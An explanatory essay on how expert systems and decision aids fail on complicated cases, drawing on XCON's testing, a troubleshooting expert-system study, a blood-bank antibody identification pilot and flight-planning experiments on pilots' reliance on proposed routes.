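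NIST's figures may not apply to brittleness, because they come mostly from bug reports and recalls, in which somebody had already recognized the program's behavior as a defect. The figures are good evidence that combinations of a few factors cause most bugs, but they cannot show how many factors it takes to make a correctly written program give bad advice.

### Acceptance tests

In late 1979, before putting XCON into service, DEC ran a careful acceptance test. The program configured the 50 most recent orders, and six specialists checked the results, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the others. XCON made 12 mistakes, 10 of them in details finer than the human staff normally worked out, and McDermott fixed them all easily. The specialists were extremely impressed, and people at DEC expected that XCON would soon configure at least 90 percent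 of orders correctly.

Between May and December of 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. McDermott sorted the causes into five groups of roughly equal size. One group was false alarms, and two others came from errors in the parts database or in the data people had typed in. The remaining two were wrong rules and missing rules, so roughly one order in six exposed a fault in XCON's knowledge of configuration. McDermott later thought the program had still been very inexperienced when it passed its test, because it had encountered "only a tiny fraction" of the possible orders.

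The test was fair by ordinary standards, since it used real orders as they came in, but it included only 50 cases. With the illustrative numbers above, a random sample of 50 would on average miss about seven of the 20 complications entirely and would have only a 2 percent chance of including any particular pair. The orders had also become more complex by the middle of 1980, so the sample no longer represented what the factories were receiving.

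A test that designers build from standard cases is even weaker. If they take the cases from the same manual as the rules, every case meets the conditions of some rule. With the same illustrative numbers, a brittle program could score 100 percent and then fail on a third of the cases in actual use.

### Adding complications to a standard case

Woods and Patterson observe that design teams find it hard to predict the complexities of real operations, though these are easy to see once someone examines the right scenarios. Testers can do better by deliberately complicating a standard case, much as researchers now alter familiar test questions for language models. XCON's history suggests a way to write such scenarios.

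The tester starts with an order that the program configures correctly and lists the assumptions behind the configuration. XCON's early rules were based on the assumptions that DEC would want to add any missing parts, that the customer would use the computer in a typical way, and that the cabinets would stand in a straight line in an indefinitely long room. Each assumption suggests a complication. The factory may want to build what it can while someone asks the customer about the missing parts, the customer may have special requirements, or the room may be small. The tester adds one of these facts and leaves the rest of the order alone, so that the tester can trace a failure to the added fact. A specialist decides on the right answer before the program runs. Then the tester combines the complications, using a covering array if there are many, and reports the scores for standard and complicated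 orders separately.

DEC ran into all three of these complications in 1980 and had to extend XCON for each. McDermott already knew about the room and had put off dealing with it because the program had no information about customers' buildings. But the complaint about missing parts shocked him, since adding them was one of the main reasons for building XCON. The programmers would probably not have listed the missing parts problem, but a factory manager knew about it from daily work. A good list therefore needs contributions from the people who will use the system, along with records of past incidents.

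If the system will advise someone during a changing situation, the scenario should also unfold over time. Woods and Patterson describe diagnostic expert systems that explained their reasoning only after they reached a conclusion. Developers tried them mainly on static problems, where the delay rarely seemed to matter. In live operations, the explanation tended to arrive when the operator was already dealing with the next event, so operators ignored the system.

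Even the best scenarios will omit some complications. According to Davis, the established way to handle these is to give the routine work to the machine and rely on a person to respond resourcefully when something unusual happens.

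## What happened when technicians followed a troubleshooting expert system?

In 1987, Roth and colleagues studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults in equipment. The program controlled the diagnosis, and the technicians had little room to be resourceful. This arrangement proved very brittle when complicating factors arose.

That verdict comes from *Behind Human Error*, which Woods, one of the study's three authors, wrote with other colleagues seven years later. *Behind Human Error* reports the direction of the result but no figures. It leaves out what the equipment was, how many technicians took part, how experienced they were, how many faults they worked on, how the researchers recorded their behavior and how often a session strayed from the path the designers expected. It also does not mention a comparison group that worked without the program. The summary is some evidence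 that this kind of teamwork can break down, but it cannot show how often it does, or whether the technicians would have done better alone. Woods had criticized this kind of program in print before the study appeared, which is no reason to dismiss the result but makes the missing figures matter more.

### The technician as data gatherer

The design assumes that the program can solve the problem by itself if someone gives it the correct data. The technician serves as the link between the program and the equipment, which the program cannot see or touch. Woods called a person in this role a data gatherer. The technician may also try to work out what is wrong, but the session has no place for that reasoning. The technician is still responsible for the repair.

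*Beyond Intelligent Interfaces* (1992) contrasts traditional expert systems, which treated the user as a data gatherer, with cooperative systems, in which the user and the program share the problem solving and can divide it differently depending on the task and on what the user knows and wants. In a traditional system, someone who has repaired the machine for twenty years has the same role as a trainee.

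Gathering data is also harder than the premise implies. *Difficulties in Troubleshooting Automated Manufacturing Systems* (1990), an empirical study of computer-controlled factories, found that even expert maintenance staff had difficulty collecting background information and testing their hypotheses, as well as making repairs and forming beliefs about the cause of a failure. The study concerned troubleshooting in general rather than work with an expert system, so it does not explain what went wrong in 1987. But it suggests that data gathering is one of the hard parts of troubleshooting, even when it is the only part the designer leaves to the technician.

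### How a session can go off course

A technician can answer every question accurately and still lead the program to a wrong conclusion. In a hypothetical case, a factory conveyor belt has stopped because its motor has burned out. The program asks the technician to measure the voltage at the motor while a colleague holds down the start button. If the motor has power but does not turn, the program diagnoses a faulty motor. If it has no power, the program checks further back along the circuit, starting with the relay that switches the motor on.

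To reach the motor's terminals, the technician opens a safety guard. To protect people's fingers, a switch cuts the power whenever the guard is open, so her meter reads zero. She enters the zero, and the program recommends a new relay. She fits one, but the belt still doesn't move. When the program prompts her for the voltage again, she opens the guard and gets another zero, and the program recommends a new control board. By the end of the afternoon she has replaced two good parts, the program has no more recommendations, and the motor is still burned out.

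The session went wrong when the technician opened the guard, and it stayed wrong because she took every later reading with the guard open. Whoever wrote the question may have been thinking of a motor on a test bench, which has no guard.

A technician who understands the conveyor might stop at the first zero reading and wonder whether she had caused it. Woods (1994) reports in *Observations from Studying Cognitive Systems in Context* that practitioners in several settings first respond to an anomaly by checking what other people or machines have been doing to the process. The technician closes the guard, measures at a terminal outside it and finds the full voltage. She now has good reason to suspect the motor. But if the program is of the simplest kind, it cannot withdraw the zero she has already entered, so she has to restart the session or finish the diagnosis without the program.

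### The complications a technician has to handle

In discussing the 1987 result, Woods and colleagues list four things that a person and a program working together must be able to handle. The examples in the table are again hypothetical.

| Complication | Example with the conveyor |
|---|---|
| Novel situation | A loose label covers the sensor that starts the belt, and no rule mentions labels |
| Special condition or context | The factory has installed a motor that runs on a lower voltage, so a normal reading looks like a fault |
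| Error in following the instructions | The technician measures at the wrong pair of terminals |
| Bug in the program | A programmer has swapped two conclusions, so the program recommends a new relay when the motor has power |

The open guard does not fit neatly into any row, because it could equally be seen as the technician's error or as a gap in the instruction.

The label and the low-voltage motor are complicating factors in the ordinary sense. The wrong terminals and the swapped conclusions are mistakes, and by the definition used so far they do not make the program brittle. They can still make the joint system brittle if neither the technician nor the program can detect them. The program has the readings but no record of where the technician put the probes. The technician can see the conveyor, but if she receives only questions and instructions, she may not know what the program is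 inferring from her answers. Either might catch the mistake with the other's information, but a session limited to questions and answers gives them little opportunity to exchange it.

### Why clearer instructions are only a partial answer

Rewriting the question to mention the guard would fix the conveyor case. Woods and colleagues accept that more careful wording removes some problems, but they argue that designers rarely have the resources to find and remove every ambiguity. They also argue that instructions detailed enough for exceptional situations would probably make ordinary cases harder to follow. A question about voltage that also covered guards, substitute motors and every possible set of terminals could fill a page, and a technician in a hurry might skip the relevant line.

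People usually manage with much shorter instructions because the listener fills in the gaps. If an experienced colleague asked for the same voltage over the phone, the technician would assume he wanted to know whether power was reaching the motor in normal use. If she reported a zero, he might ask whether the guard was open. Woods and colleagues consider the ability to detect and repair misunderstandings fundamental to human conversation. Because the program acts on what the data gatherer enters rather than what she means, she has to catch and correct most misunderstandings herself.

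To fill a gap correctly, a person needs to know roughly what the step is for. Woods and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Smith and Goodman in which people assembled an electrical circuit. Those given only a sequence of steps made more errors than those whose instructions also related the steps to the circuit's structure and function. The participants were assembling a circuit from instructions, not diagnosing one with an expert system, but the finding still bears directly on the data-gatherer role, because a program that issues one request after another puts its user in much the same position as those given only the steps.

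### Passive and active technicians

A passive technician accepts the role the program assigns, collecting the information it requests, following its instructions and leaving the diagnosis to it. An active technician also forms her own view of the fault, judges whether each request makes sense given that view, and tries to steer the session when it does not. If the program controls the order of questions, she may have to steer indirectly, by repeating a test, correcting an earlier answer or starting again.

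A passive technician is in trouble as soon as the program goes wrong, because nobody is checking its direction. An active technician can still fail. Woods and colleagues describe separate research, also from 1987, on nuclear power plant operators who used paper instructions during simulated and real accidents. The operators had two kinds of problems. Some kept following the instructions by rote when changing circumstances called for something else. Others correctly recognized that the standard response was inadequate but adapted it badly, for example by missing a side effect.

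Both kinds of error could occur at the conveyor. The passive technician replaces the relay and the control board. An active one might realize that the guard switch explains the zero reading, bypass the switch to get a proper reading, and forget to reconnect it. She would then have found the fault but left a machine that can injure the next person who opens the guard. The operators' errors also show that people can follow instructions too rigidly even without a computer, so the 1987 result should not be attributed entirely to the technicians' faith in an intelligent machine.

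Observing technicians and comparing the active ones with the passive ones would not reliably show how much an active approach helps. Experienced technicians are more likely to question a program and also more likely to find the fault without it, so active technicians could do better even if questioning the program contributed nothing. Problem difficulty could have the opposite effect. Technicians have most reason to take over when a session is already going badly, which would make the active approach look worse than it is.

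A fairer test would randomly assign technicians to follow the program, use it as they saw fit, or work without it. All three groups would work on the same faults, some with an added complication and some without. The researchers would record wrong repairs, time spent, and whether each technician eventually found the fault. They would also need to test several programs and kinds of equipment before generalizing very far, since second-guessing a program may be easy with a conveyor but nearly impossible with a sealed circuit board.

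Finding out whether people adapt instructions would require watching them work, because they do not always report it. After the Three Mile Island accident, managers at one nuclear plant required staff to follow written procedures exactly. Woods and colleagues recount a 1993 study by Hirschhorn, who found that the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and that official changes took a long time. Staff risked blame both for departing from a procedure and for following a bad one. They developed what Hirschhorn called a covert work system, which one worker described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

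Technicians who quietly work around an expert system could create the same false impression. Suppose a technician realizes the guard is open, takes the reading properly and enters the full voltage without comment. The program's log would show a textbook session that ended in the right diagnosis, and its designers would have no reason to change the question.

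## What happened when software did part of a blood-bank analysis?

In the blood-bank study, medical technologists kept control of the diagnosis and the software did at most part of the work, whereas the troubleshooting program ran the whole diagnosis and left the technician to gather data. The blood-bank approach is more cautious, but a mistake in one part of the analysis can still spoil the result because each step builds on earlier ones.

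Red blood cells carry surface molecules called antigens, which differ from person to person. Someone exposed to a foreign antigen through a transfusion or a pregnancy may develop an antibody against it. If that person later receives blood with the same antigen, the antibody can destroy the transfused cells. A laboratory that has identified the antibody can look for blood without the antigen. Beaumont's *Interpretation of Antibody Investigations* (2022), a procedure for a group of hospitals in Michigan, states that the goals of such an investigation are to identify whatever antibodies are causing the unexpected reactions and to rule out all the other common ones that could harm the patient.

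### Ruling out antibodies

The technologist mixes the patient's serum, the liquid part of the blood that contains the antibodies, with several samples of red cells. The supplier of the cells provides a chart of the antigens on each sample. If the serum contains an antibody to one of a sample's antigens, that sample should react, usually by clumping. For each sample that does not react, the technologist crosses off the antibodies that match its antigens. She then checks which of the remaining antibodies would explain the reactions she saw.

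The table shows a made-up panel of five cells, shorter than a real one, with results for two hypothetical patients. Jka and Jkb are alternative forms of one antigen, and Fya and Fyb are alternative forms of another. An antibody is named after the antigen it targets, so anti-K attacks cells that carry K.

| Cell | Jka | Jkb | Fya | Fyb | K | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
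| 1 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | reacts | reacts weakly |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | reacts | no reaction |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no | no | no reaction | no reaction |
| 4 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | reacts | reacts weakly |
| 5 | no | yes | no | yes | no | no reaction | no reaction |

The first patient is a textbook case with a single strong antibody, anti-Jka. Cells 3 and 5 did not react, so the technologist crosses off anti-Jkb, anti-Fya and anti-Fyb. That leaves anti-Jka and anti-K. Anti-K cannot explain why cell 2 reacted, since that cell has no K, but anti-Jka explains all three reactions. The technologist still has to check for anti-K as well, because both of the cells with K also have Jka and would have reacted anyway. She tests one more cell, with K but without Jka, and it does not react, which rules out anti-K.

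### The same antibody, only weaker

The second patient also has anti-Jka, but it is weak. Everyone inherits two copies of the gene for the Jka antigen. A cell with Jka and no Jkb normally comes from a donor with two copies of the Jka version. A cell with both antigens comes from a donor with one copy of each version and tends to carry less Jka, so a weak antibody may react with the first kind of cell and not the second. Blood bankers call this effect dosage. Guidance from AABB, a professional association for blood banking, lists it among the reasons an antibody may react with only some of the cells that have its antigen.

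This time only cells 1 and 4 react. If the technologist rules out antibodies exactly as before, cell 2 eliminates anti-Jka, because it has Jka and did not react. Cells 3 and 5 eliminate the same three antibodies as last time. Only anti-K remains, and it fits the results perfectly because K is present on exactly the two cells that reacted, but it is the wrong answer. The hospital will look for blood without K. Since most donors have Jka, the patient will probably receive cells that the anti-Jka can attack.

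Laboratories guard against this error by ruling out an antibody only on a cell with a double dose of its antigen, the standard precaution taught in LabCE's *Antibody Identification*. Cell 2 has a single dose of Jka, so under this rule it can't be used to rule out anti-Jka. Two candidates remain, so the technologist knows that she needs more tests, which is much safer than reaching a wrong answer.

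Waselk (2024) compared how two universities teach the method and found that they apply the precaution differently. Minnesota requires a double dose for almost every antigen on the panel, while Utah requires it only for twelve antigens thought to vary with dose. Both policies would protect the second patient. But software that rules out antibodies needs one policy fixed in advance, and a technologist who learned a different one may not realize that the program crosses off antibodies by a slightly different rule than hers. Even the strictest policy can wrongly rule out an antibody that is too weak to react with a double dose.

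### Second antibodies and treated cells

Another complication is that one antibody can hide another, as the dead amplifier hid the torn speaker in the stereo example. Suppose the first patient had anti-K as well as the strong anti-Jka. The five results would be the same, because every cell with K also has Jka. *Design concepts underlying the use of an expert system to teach diagnostic reasoning* (Smith, Obradovich and colleagues, 1998) lists masking and noisy data as classic features of the kind of inference the task requires. Some of the noise comes from the laboratory. Bobryk, a blood-bank scientist, writes that staff who perform the widely used gel test by hand have to control variation in the procedure to get the test's full benefit.

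Technologists can often separate two antibodies by changing the test conditions. *The use of computers in teaching clinical laboratory science* (Miller, Smith and colleagues, 1993) describes a patient with both anti-Lea and anti-Fya. Anti-Lea reacts best at room temperature or below, and it showed up in the first phase of testing. Anti-Fya appeared only in a later phase, after the addition of anti-human globulin, a reagent that makes antibody-coated cells clump. In the initial screen, one antibody accounted for the first cell's reaction and the other for the second's. Someone who pooled the results of the two phases and looked for a single antibody would have been trying to explain a pattern produced by two.

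Changing the test conditions can also make the usual way of ruling out an antibody unreliable. Normally, a technologist rules out an antibody when a cell has the matching antigen and does not react. Laboratories sometimes treat the test cells with enzymes, which leave reactions with anti-Lea intact but destroy those with anti-Fya. A treated cell will not react with anti-Fya however much of it the patient has, so the lack of a reaction is no reason to rule out the antibody.

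Miller and colleagues, from the Ohio State University group that also ran the 1996 pilot, described a tutoring program for students. While developing it, they studied how experts solve these cases and found that textbooks on antibody identification left out many parts of the process. One expert called implausible answers from apparently normal methods "unicorns" and advised going back to check more closely. An example is anti-K that reacts strongly but only in the first phase of testing, which is unlikely for that antibody. The tutor's 30 cases included some on which practicing technologists had arrived at unicorns.

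This kind of check works only if the wrong answer looks odd. The second patient's wrong answer, anti-K, is an ordinary antibody, so it doesn't look odd from the pattern alone. The best clue is that the reactions were weak, but a program that records only whether a cell reacted would discard that information.

### How a wrong elimination reaches the final answer

A hypothetical program, deliberately crude and not meant to describe the one in the pilot, completes the ruling-out step whenever the technologist asks. It crosses off an antibody if any cell with its antigen fails to react. With the first patient, it saves her some tedious work and makes no mistakes. With the second, it crosses off anti-Jka and gives her a chart on which anti-K is the only candidate left. She can still reach the wrong answer even if she makes no reasoning errors after that.

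If the program wrongly leaves an antibody on the list, the technologist will probably run another test and eliminate it, but if the program wrongly removes one, none of the remaining steps require her to look at that antibody again.

Later tests could still expose the mistake, but the mistake affects which tests the technologist chooses. A common check on the final answer is the rule of three, which calls for three cells that have the antigen and react, and three that lack it and do not. The second patient's results already include three cells without K that did not react and two with K that did, so she needs one more cell with K. If that cell also happens to have a double dose of Jka, it reacts, and the rule appears to confirm anti-K. If it lacks Jka, it does not react, and she discovers that something is wrong. She would have deliberately chosen a cell with K but without Jka if anti-Jka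 were still on her list, because it distinguishes between the two candidates, but with anti-Jka crossed off she has no particular reason to prefer one.

According to Waselk, the rule of three ensures 95 percent confidence that the most likely antibody is the correct one. The figure presumably comes from the 20 ways to choose which three of six cells react. Only one of them matches the antigen exactly, so a pattern unrelated to K would match it by chance one time in 20. This is useful protection against coincidence, but the second patient's results are related to K, because the cells on this panel that carry K are also the ones with a double dose of Jka. Testing more cells with that combination would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

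Another check is to test the patient's own red cells, since people do not normally make these antibodies against antigens they carry. If the patient has K, anti-K is very unlikely. Most people lack K, however, so this check usually would not count against anti-K. Testing the patient's cells for Jka would be more informative because it would show that anti-Jka is possible. But again, the technologist has reason to run that test only if she is still considering anti-Jka.

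The technologist could have made the same mistake herself, as many people do. An instructor who watched two classes use the tutor told Miller and colleagues that she was surprised by how many students got basic ideas like ruling out wrong. *Empirical evaluation of the transfusion medicine tutor* (2020) cites earlier research in which many students and other laboratory personnel had serious difficulty identifying antibodies, especially weak or multiple ones. That was a good reason to help them with ruling out. But a simple ruling-out program is also most likely to go wrong when antibodies are weak or multiple, so the technologist has to catch its errors on the problems she finds hardest.

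A technologist can make the same mistake by hand, but to rule out anti-Jka she has to look at cell 2. The chart shows Jka and Jkb side by side there, so she may notice that the cell has only a single dose of Jka. When the program rules out anti-Jka, she sees the antibody crossed off without necessarily looking at cell 2.

Now suppose a critiquing program uses the same crude rule. The technologist does the ruling out, and the program flags any marks that differ from its own. If she leaves anti-Jka on the list, the program will wrongly flag it as eliminated by cell 2. But she has just examined cell 2 and knows why she left the antibody on, so she is in a good position to reject the comment. If she carelessly crosses it off, the program lacks the same precaution and shows no warning, so the patient is no better off than under the automating design.

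### The pilot study

Guerlain and colleagues compared two such designs by testing them with working certified technologists rather than students. They wanted partly to learn whether users could stay "in the loop", applying their own expertise and treating the computer as a tool. According to the abstract, the automating design "induced a 29 percent increase in errors relative to" the critiquing design.

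That single figure covers the whole experiment. The abstract does not give the error count for each group, describe the cases, or identify those that exceeded the software's competence. It also does not define an error, which could be a wrong final answer or a wrong mark along the way. A technologist who accepted a bad elimination and later corrected it would have made an error only under the second definition.

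The wording most naturally describes a relative increase. If technologists with the critiquing version got 20 of every 100 analyses wrong, those with the automating version would have got about 26 wrong, a modest disadvantage. But writers often say "percent" when they mean percentage points, and on that reading the second number would be 49, or about half. Since the abstract gives no error rates, the relative reading is safer, and the abstract's wording alone doesn't justify citing the study as evidence of the larger effect.

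Where the extra errors occurred matters just as much. Suppose each group analyzed 50 standard cases and 50 complicated ones, and one group made 20 errors while the other made 26. If both groups made 5 errors on the standard cases, but one made 15 on the complicated cases and the other made 21, brittleness would be the obvious explanation. If errors instead rose from 10 to 13 on both kinds of case, the cause would be more general. For example, the automating version might be awkward to use, or people might pay less attention to a chart they had not marked themselves. The overall figure fits either pattern, although the article's title concerns brittleness.

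In a sample of 32, chance alone can also produce large differences between groups. If each group had 16 people and everyone solved one case, seven wrong answers in one group and nine in the other would be a 29 percent increase, though the groups would differ by only two people. If the software made no difference and the 16 wrong answers fell among the 32 people at random, the groups would differ by at least two errors about 72 percent of the time. Even a gap of 31 percentage points, with five wrong answers in one group and ten in the other, would arise by chance about 16 percent of the time (counting gaps in either direction).

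The real experiment may have done better than this, because giving each person several cases produces more data, though not in proportion to the number of analyses. A technologist who misunderstands dosage will tend to make the same mistake on every case that involves it, so four wrong answers from her are much weaker evidence than one wrong answer from each of four people.

A bigger sample would not settle whether the automation did any harm, because the two versions differed both in who completed the subtasks and in whether the software commented on the technologist's work. Either difference could have produced the result. If technologists with no software would have got 30 analyses in 100 wrong, and critiquing cut this to 20 and automation to 26, then automation would have prevented four errors but still appeared in the abstract as a 29 or 30 percent increase in errors. The comparison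 can show only that one design did worse than the other, so "induced" is a strong word for the result.

That may be all a hospital needs to know to choose between these two programs, and the pilot gives it some reason to prefer critiquing. To test whether a brittle program leads people into errors they would otherwise have avoided, the experiment needs a group that works without the program, and cases that the researchers choose in advance because the program will get them wrong. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) used a group without the program as a control for critiquing software in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*.

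## What happened when software proposed routes to flight planners?

The software in the flight-planning experiments could propose a complete solution, sometimes before the person had looked at the problem, whereas the software in the blood-bank study completed one step of an analysis. The flight-planning experiments also included a group that worked without any proposals.

An airliner rarely follows its original flight plan exactly. When storms grow, airports close or passengers fall ill, the crew has to work out a new route with air traffic controllers and the airline's dispatchers, who help plan flights from the ground. A route is a chain of named points on the map, called navigational fixes, and the jet routes that connect them. The planner also chooses altitudes.

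Suppose a line of thunderstorms lies across the route. A wide detour burns more fuel and makes passengers late, while a tight one saves fuel and time but leaves little room if the storm moves in an unexpected direction. A longer detour may be faster if it has a tailwind. Planners have to weigh safety, fuel, time and comfort against each other with no agreed way to convert one into another, and there may be hundreds of possible routes.

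The textbook case for software that looks for the shortest route around bad weather is a compact storm that behaves as forecast. An unreliable forecast complicates this case, because the shortest route around the predicted storm may run into the real one.

### Who took part

Several publications report these results and are easy to mistake for separate studies. The 1994 article by Layton and colleagues covers 30 pilots, and the 1997 article by Smith et al. covers 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers. The dispatchers' results had already appeared in a 1993 report by Layton, McCoy and colleagues, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, which describes its experiment as identical to an earlier one with 30 pilots. A 1992 conference paper by Layton, Smith and colleagues, *An empirical evaluation of computer-based tools to aid in enroute flight planning*, also describes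 30 airline pilots and three designs.

These are almost certainly the same 30 people, because the teams overlap and the software and number of pilots are the same. Adding up the participants in the 1994 and 1997 articles gives 87, but that counts these 30 twice, and there were only 57.

The detailed results below come from the pilots, all men, who worked for eight major airlines. They had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours, ranging from 1,200 to 28,000, according to the longer technical report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*. Each pilot spent about an hour and a half learning the software and about as long thinking aloud while working on the same four flights in the same order.

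### The three versions of the software

All three versions ran on a computer with two screens. One showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its route and either the current weather or the forecast for an hour later. The other listed each leg of a route with its altitude and turbulence, and compared the arrival time, remaining fuel and distance of up to four routes. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each version.

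In the *sketching* version, the pilot displayed the fixes and clicked on them one after another to draw a detour. The software filled in the most economical altitudes, the arrival times and the fuel remaining, but never suggested where to go. The pilot could compare the result with the original route, change it or draw another.

In the *search* version, the pilot could still sketch routes, but he could also set a destination and the most turbulence and precipitation he would accept. The software then looked for the shortest route within those limits. If he didn't like the result, he could change the limits and search again.

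The *automatic* version included both of these tools and also showed a detour on the map as soon as the pilot opened the case. The software had found this route by running its own search, with the limits set to no turbulence and no precipitation. The researchers told the pilot that he could accept the route, keep the original plan or develop his own.

The weather data were therefore the same for everyone. The versions differed in who produced the first detour and when the pilot saw it.

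| Flight | Choice counted | Sketching | Search | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago | Software's tight northern detour | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Faster northern detour | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor eastern detour | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Shorter northern detour | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

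### Where the proposals helped

The proposals were most useful on the flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois. A solid line of thunderstorms blocked the way, and a pilot could go around either end. The two detours were nearly the same length, but the northern one had tailwinds and the southern one had headwinds. The southern storm cell looked smaller on the map, which made that end tempting. Four pilots in the sketching group went south, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Only one pilot in the search group and none in the automatic group went that way.

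Layton and colleagues partly blame missing data, since three of the sketching pilots never displayed the winds. Missing data can't fully explain the pilots' choices, however. Seven of the ten search pilots did not display the winds either, yet nearly all of them went north because the software had given them a good route. Eight of the sketching pilots drew detours in both directions, so at least two of the four who went south had drawn a northern route and could have compared the fuel figures.

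On this flight, the software searched for the shortest route rather than the one that would burn the least fuel, and the shortest route happened to have the better winds.

On the Portland flight, every pilot went north around the storm, but six of the ten sketching pilots stayed farther from it than the software's route did. Two sketching pilots also left the original route later than they should have, which wasted fuel. Layton and colleagues considered both the software's route and the wider ones reasonable, so the result shows that the software version affected what pilots did, but not that either choice was a mistake.

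### The poor route through Texas

On the flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, storms covered a large area. Some reached 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. A pilot could detour east or west. The eastern route ran between two large, severe thunderstorm cells and passed very close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are notoriously volatile, and the two cells could easily have grown together. The western route had some turbulence in its last third but was the more sensible choice.

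The software proposed the eastern route because its search treated the forecast as certain, so a route through a forecast gap between two cells was within the limits. The researchers built this case from real weather data and chose it because they knew the proposal would be poor. They wanted to see whether pilots would use their own knowledge of forecasts to reject it.

Stricter limits made the software's advice worse. A search pilot who asked for no turbulence and no precipitation got the eastern route, which was more dangerous than the western route given to one who allowed a little of each.

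One search pilot allowed light turbulence and precipitation, received the western route, compared it with the original plan and accepted it. Another asked for none and received the eastern route, which was a bad proposal. He studied the weather further and then sketched a western route himself, so both pilots ended up with a good plan.

In the end, four pilots using the automatic version, three using the search version and one using the sketching version chose the eastern route. Smith and colleagues write in the abstract of their technical report that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", which means four pilots instead of one. "Caused" is too strong, because a gap at least this large would arise about 30 percent of the time if the five poor choices fell at random among the 20 pilots using the sketching and automatic versions. Layton and colleagues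 gave significance tests for several other comparisons but not for this one.

Including the dispatchers could strengthen the evidence. If they were divided almost evenly among the versions and chose as the pilots did, about eight of 19 people with the automatic version and two of 19 with the sketching version would have taken the poor route. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. The abstract of the article by Smith et al. reports that an early recommendation can significantly affect a person's decisions, but it doesn't give separate figures for pilots and dispatchers or the number of people who chose a poor route.

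Pilots also chose poor routes without suggestions from the software. The sketching pilot found the eastern route by himself, and another pilot went all the way around the eastern side of the storms, using 24 percent more fuel than the western route required.

### How a proposal changes what people look at

Layton and colleagues explain the effect through the steps that each version required, and their clearest evidence comes from the Portland flight. A pilot who sketched his own route had to build the detour one leg at a time. At a fix north of the storm, he could either continue past the storm or start turning south toward the destination. He zoomed in on the map to choose the next fix and saw that the shorter leg passed close to the storm's forecast position, which made him wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

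The pilots' spoken comments support this account. One pilot who was sketching a route talked about what would happen if the weather system moved farther north, and "how much further north we could go". Another adjusted a southern alternative while drawing it, in case the storm moved farther south than forecast.

Of the 20 pilots who could have the software find a route, 18 looked at the finished detour on the map of the whole country, and at that scale the same leg looked fine. One of them requested a route with no turbulence or precipitation, checked its time and fuel, and accepted it without mentioning the forecast. Half of the 20 never displayed the jet routes on this flight, although every pilot who sketched routes by hand did.

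Pilots' spoken comments are imperfect evidence of what they think. A pilot who says nothing about the forecast may still have considered it, and one who spends several minutes clicking on fixes has more chances to talk. On the Portland flight, however, the routes match the comments, since the pilots who talked about uncertainty kept farther from the storm than the others did.

According to Smith and colleagues, a proposal affects both which options people generate and how they evaluate them. On the Portland flight, it seems to have led pilots to generate fewer options. Four of the ten sketching pilots worked out detours on both sides of the storm, while none of the other 20 did.

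On the Texas flight, by contrast, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the search group. The proposal had not stopped them from looking for alternatives, so the trouble must have come when they compared the routes.

Several pilots whose software proposed routes automatically chose the poor plan in much the same way. They noted the software's eastern route, then produced a western one by sketching it or changing the limits. They displayed the predicted turbulence, saw that the western route had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end, and rejected it for that reason alone. They had no other plausible route, so they went back to the eastern one. They gave no sign of having considered how uncertain the weather around it was.

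The pilots' check for forecast turbulence could not have exposed the problem, because the software had picked the eastern route precisely because the forecast showed no turbulence or precipitation along it. To catch the mistake, the pilots had to ask how much they trusted the forecast, and nothing on the turbulence display would prompt them to ask that.

Building a route leg by leg doesn't always make people more careful, either. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route made a series of local decisions. He had zoomed in near Denver and was looking at the forecast, which showed storms just south of Pueblo that were not on the current weather map. He turned away from them, and at the following fix he again considered only the next leg. These choices took him between the two severe cells. He never compared the eastern route as a whole with a western one, and when the researchers interviewed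 him afterwards, he said the western route was clearly better.

Layton and colleagues compare an oversight of their own to the behavior of the pilots in the automatic version. They had predicted that proposals would make people think less about uncertainty, but they did not realize that this would matter on the Portland flight until they saw the results.

### Deference, saved effort and reasonable trust

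Another explanation is that the pilots deferred to the computer. This is called over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's output when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. The four pilots in the automatic group who chose the eastern route did over-rely on the software by that definition. But Layton and colleagues object that the label is too shallow to guide a designer, because it doesn't explain how the pilots came to accept the route.

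The Texas results don't fit well with the idea that pilots blindly accepted the computer's proposal. All but one of the pilots in the automatic group worked out a second kind of route, so at least three of the four who chose the eastern route had considered an alternative in detail. One of the four later said he would prefer the western route, which would be odd if he thought the computer knew best.

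A milder form of deference is harder to rule out. A pilot might look at alternatives but reject them for faults that he would not look for in the computer's route. This would produce much the same behavior as the researchers' preferred explanation. One pilot praised the software by saying that using it was "like delegating responsibility", which hints at deference. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by showing some pilots the eastern route as the computer's proposal and others the same route as a colleague's rough idea. If both groups chose the route equally often, the computer's authority would have little to do with their choice.

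Pilots may also have accepted proposals to save effort. That fits the Portland flight, where the pilots with proposals explored less. On the Texas flight, it doesn't fit the automatic group, who explored more than anyone else. It fits the search group better, since they explored least and only one of them displayed the winds. Perhaps pilots stopped looking when a proposed route seemed fine and worked harder when it seemed doubtful. This would be a sensible way to use limited time, but it could lead them to accept a bad route that looked good.

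Another possibility is that the pilots had good reason to trust the software. Before the Texas flight, those with the automatic version had already seen it propose two good routes, and nothing in those cases would have warned them about the third. But the groups had differed on the first flight, before the software had much of a record. A pilot can also reasonably trust a program to add up fuel and distances but rely on their own greater knowledge of summer storms in Texas. The experiment cannot show how much the earlier successes mattered, because all the pilots had the flights in the same order instead of half starting with the poor proposal.

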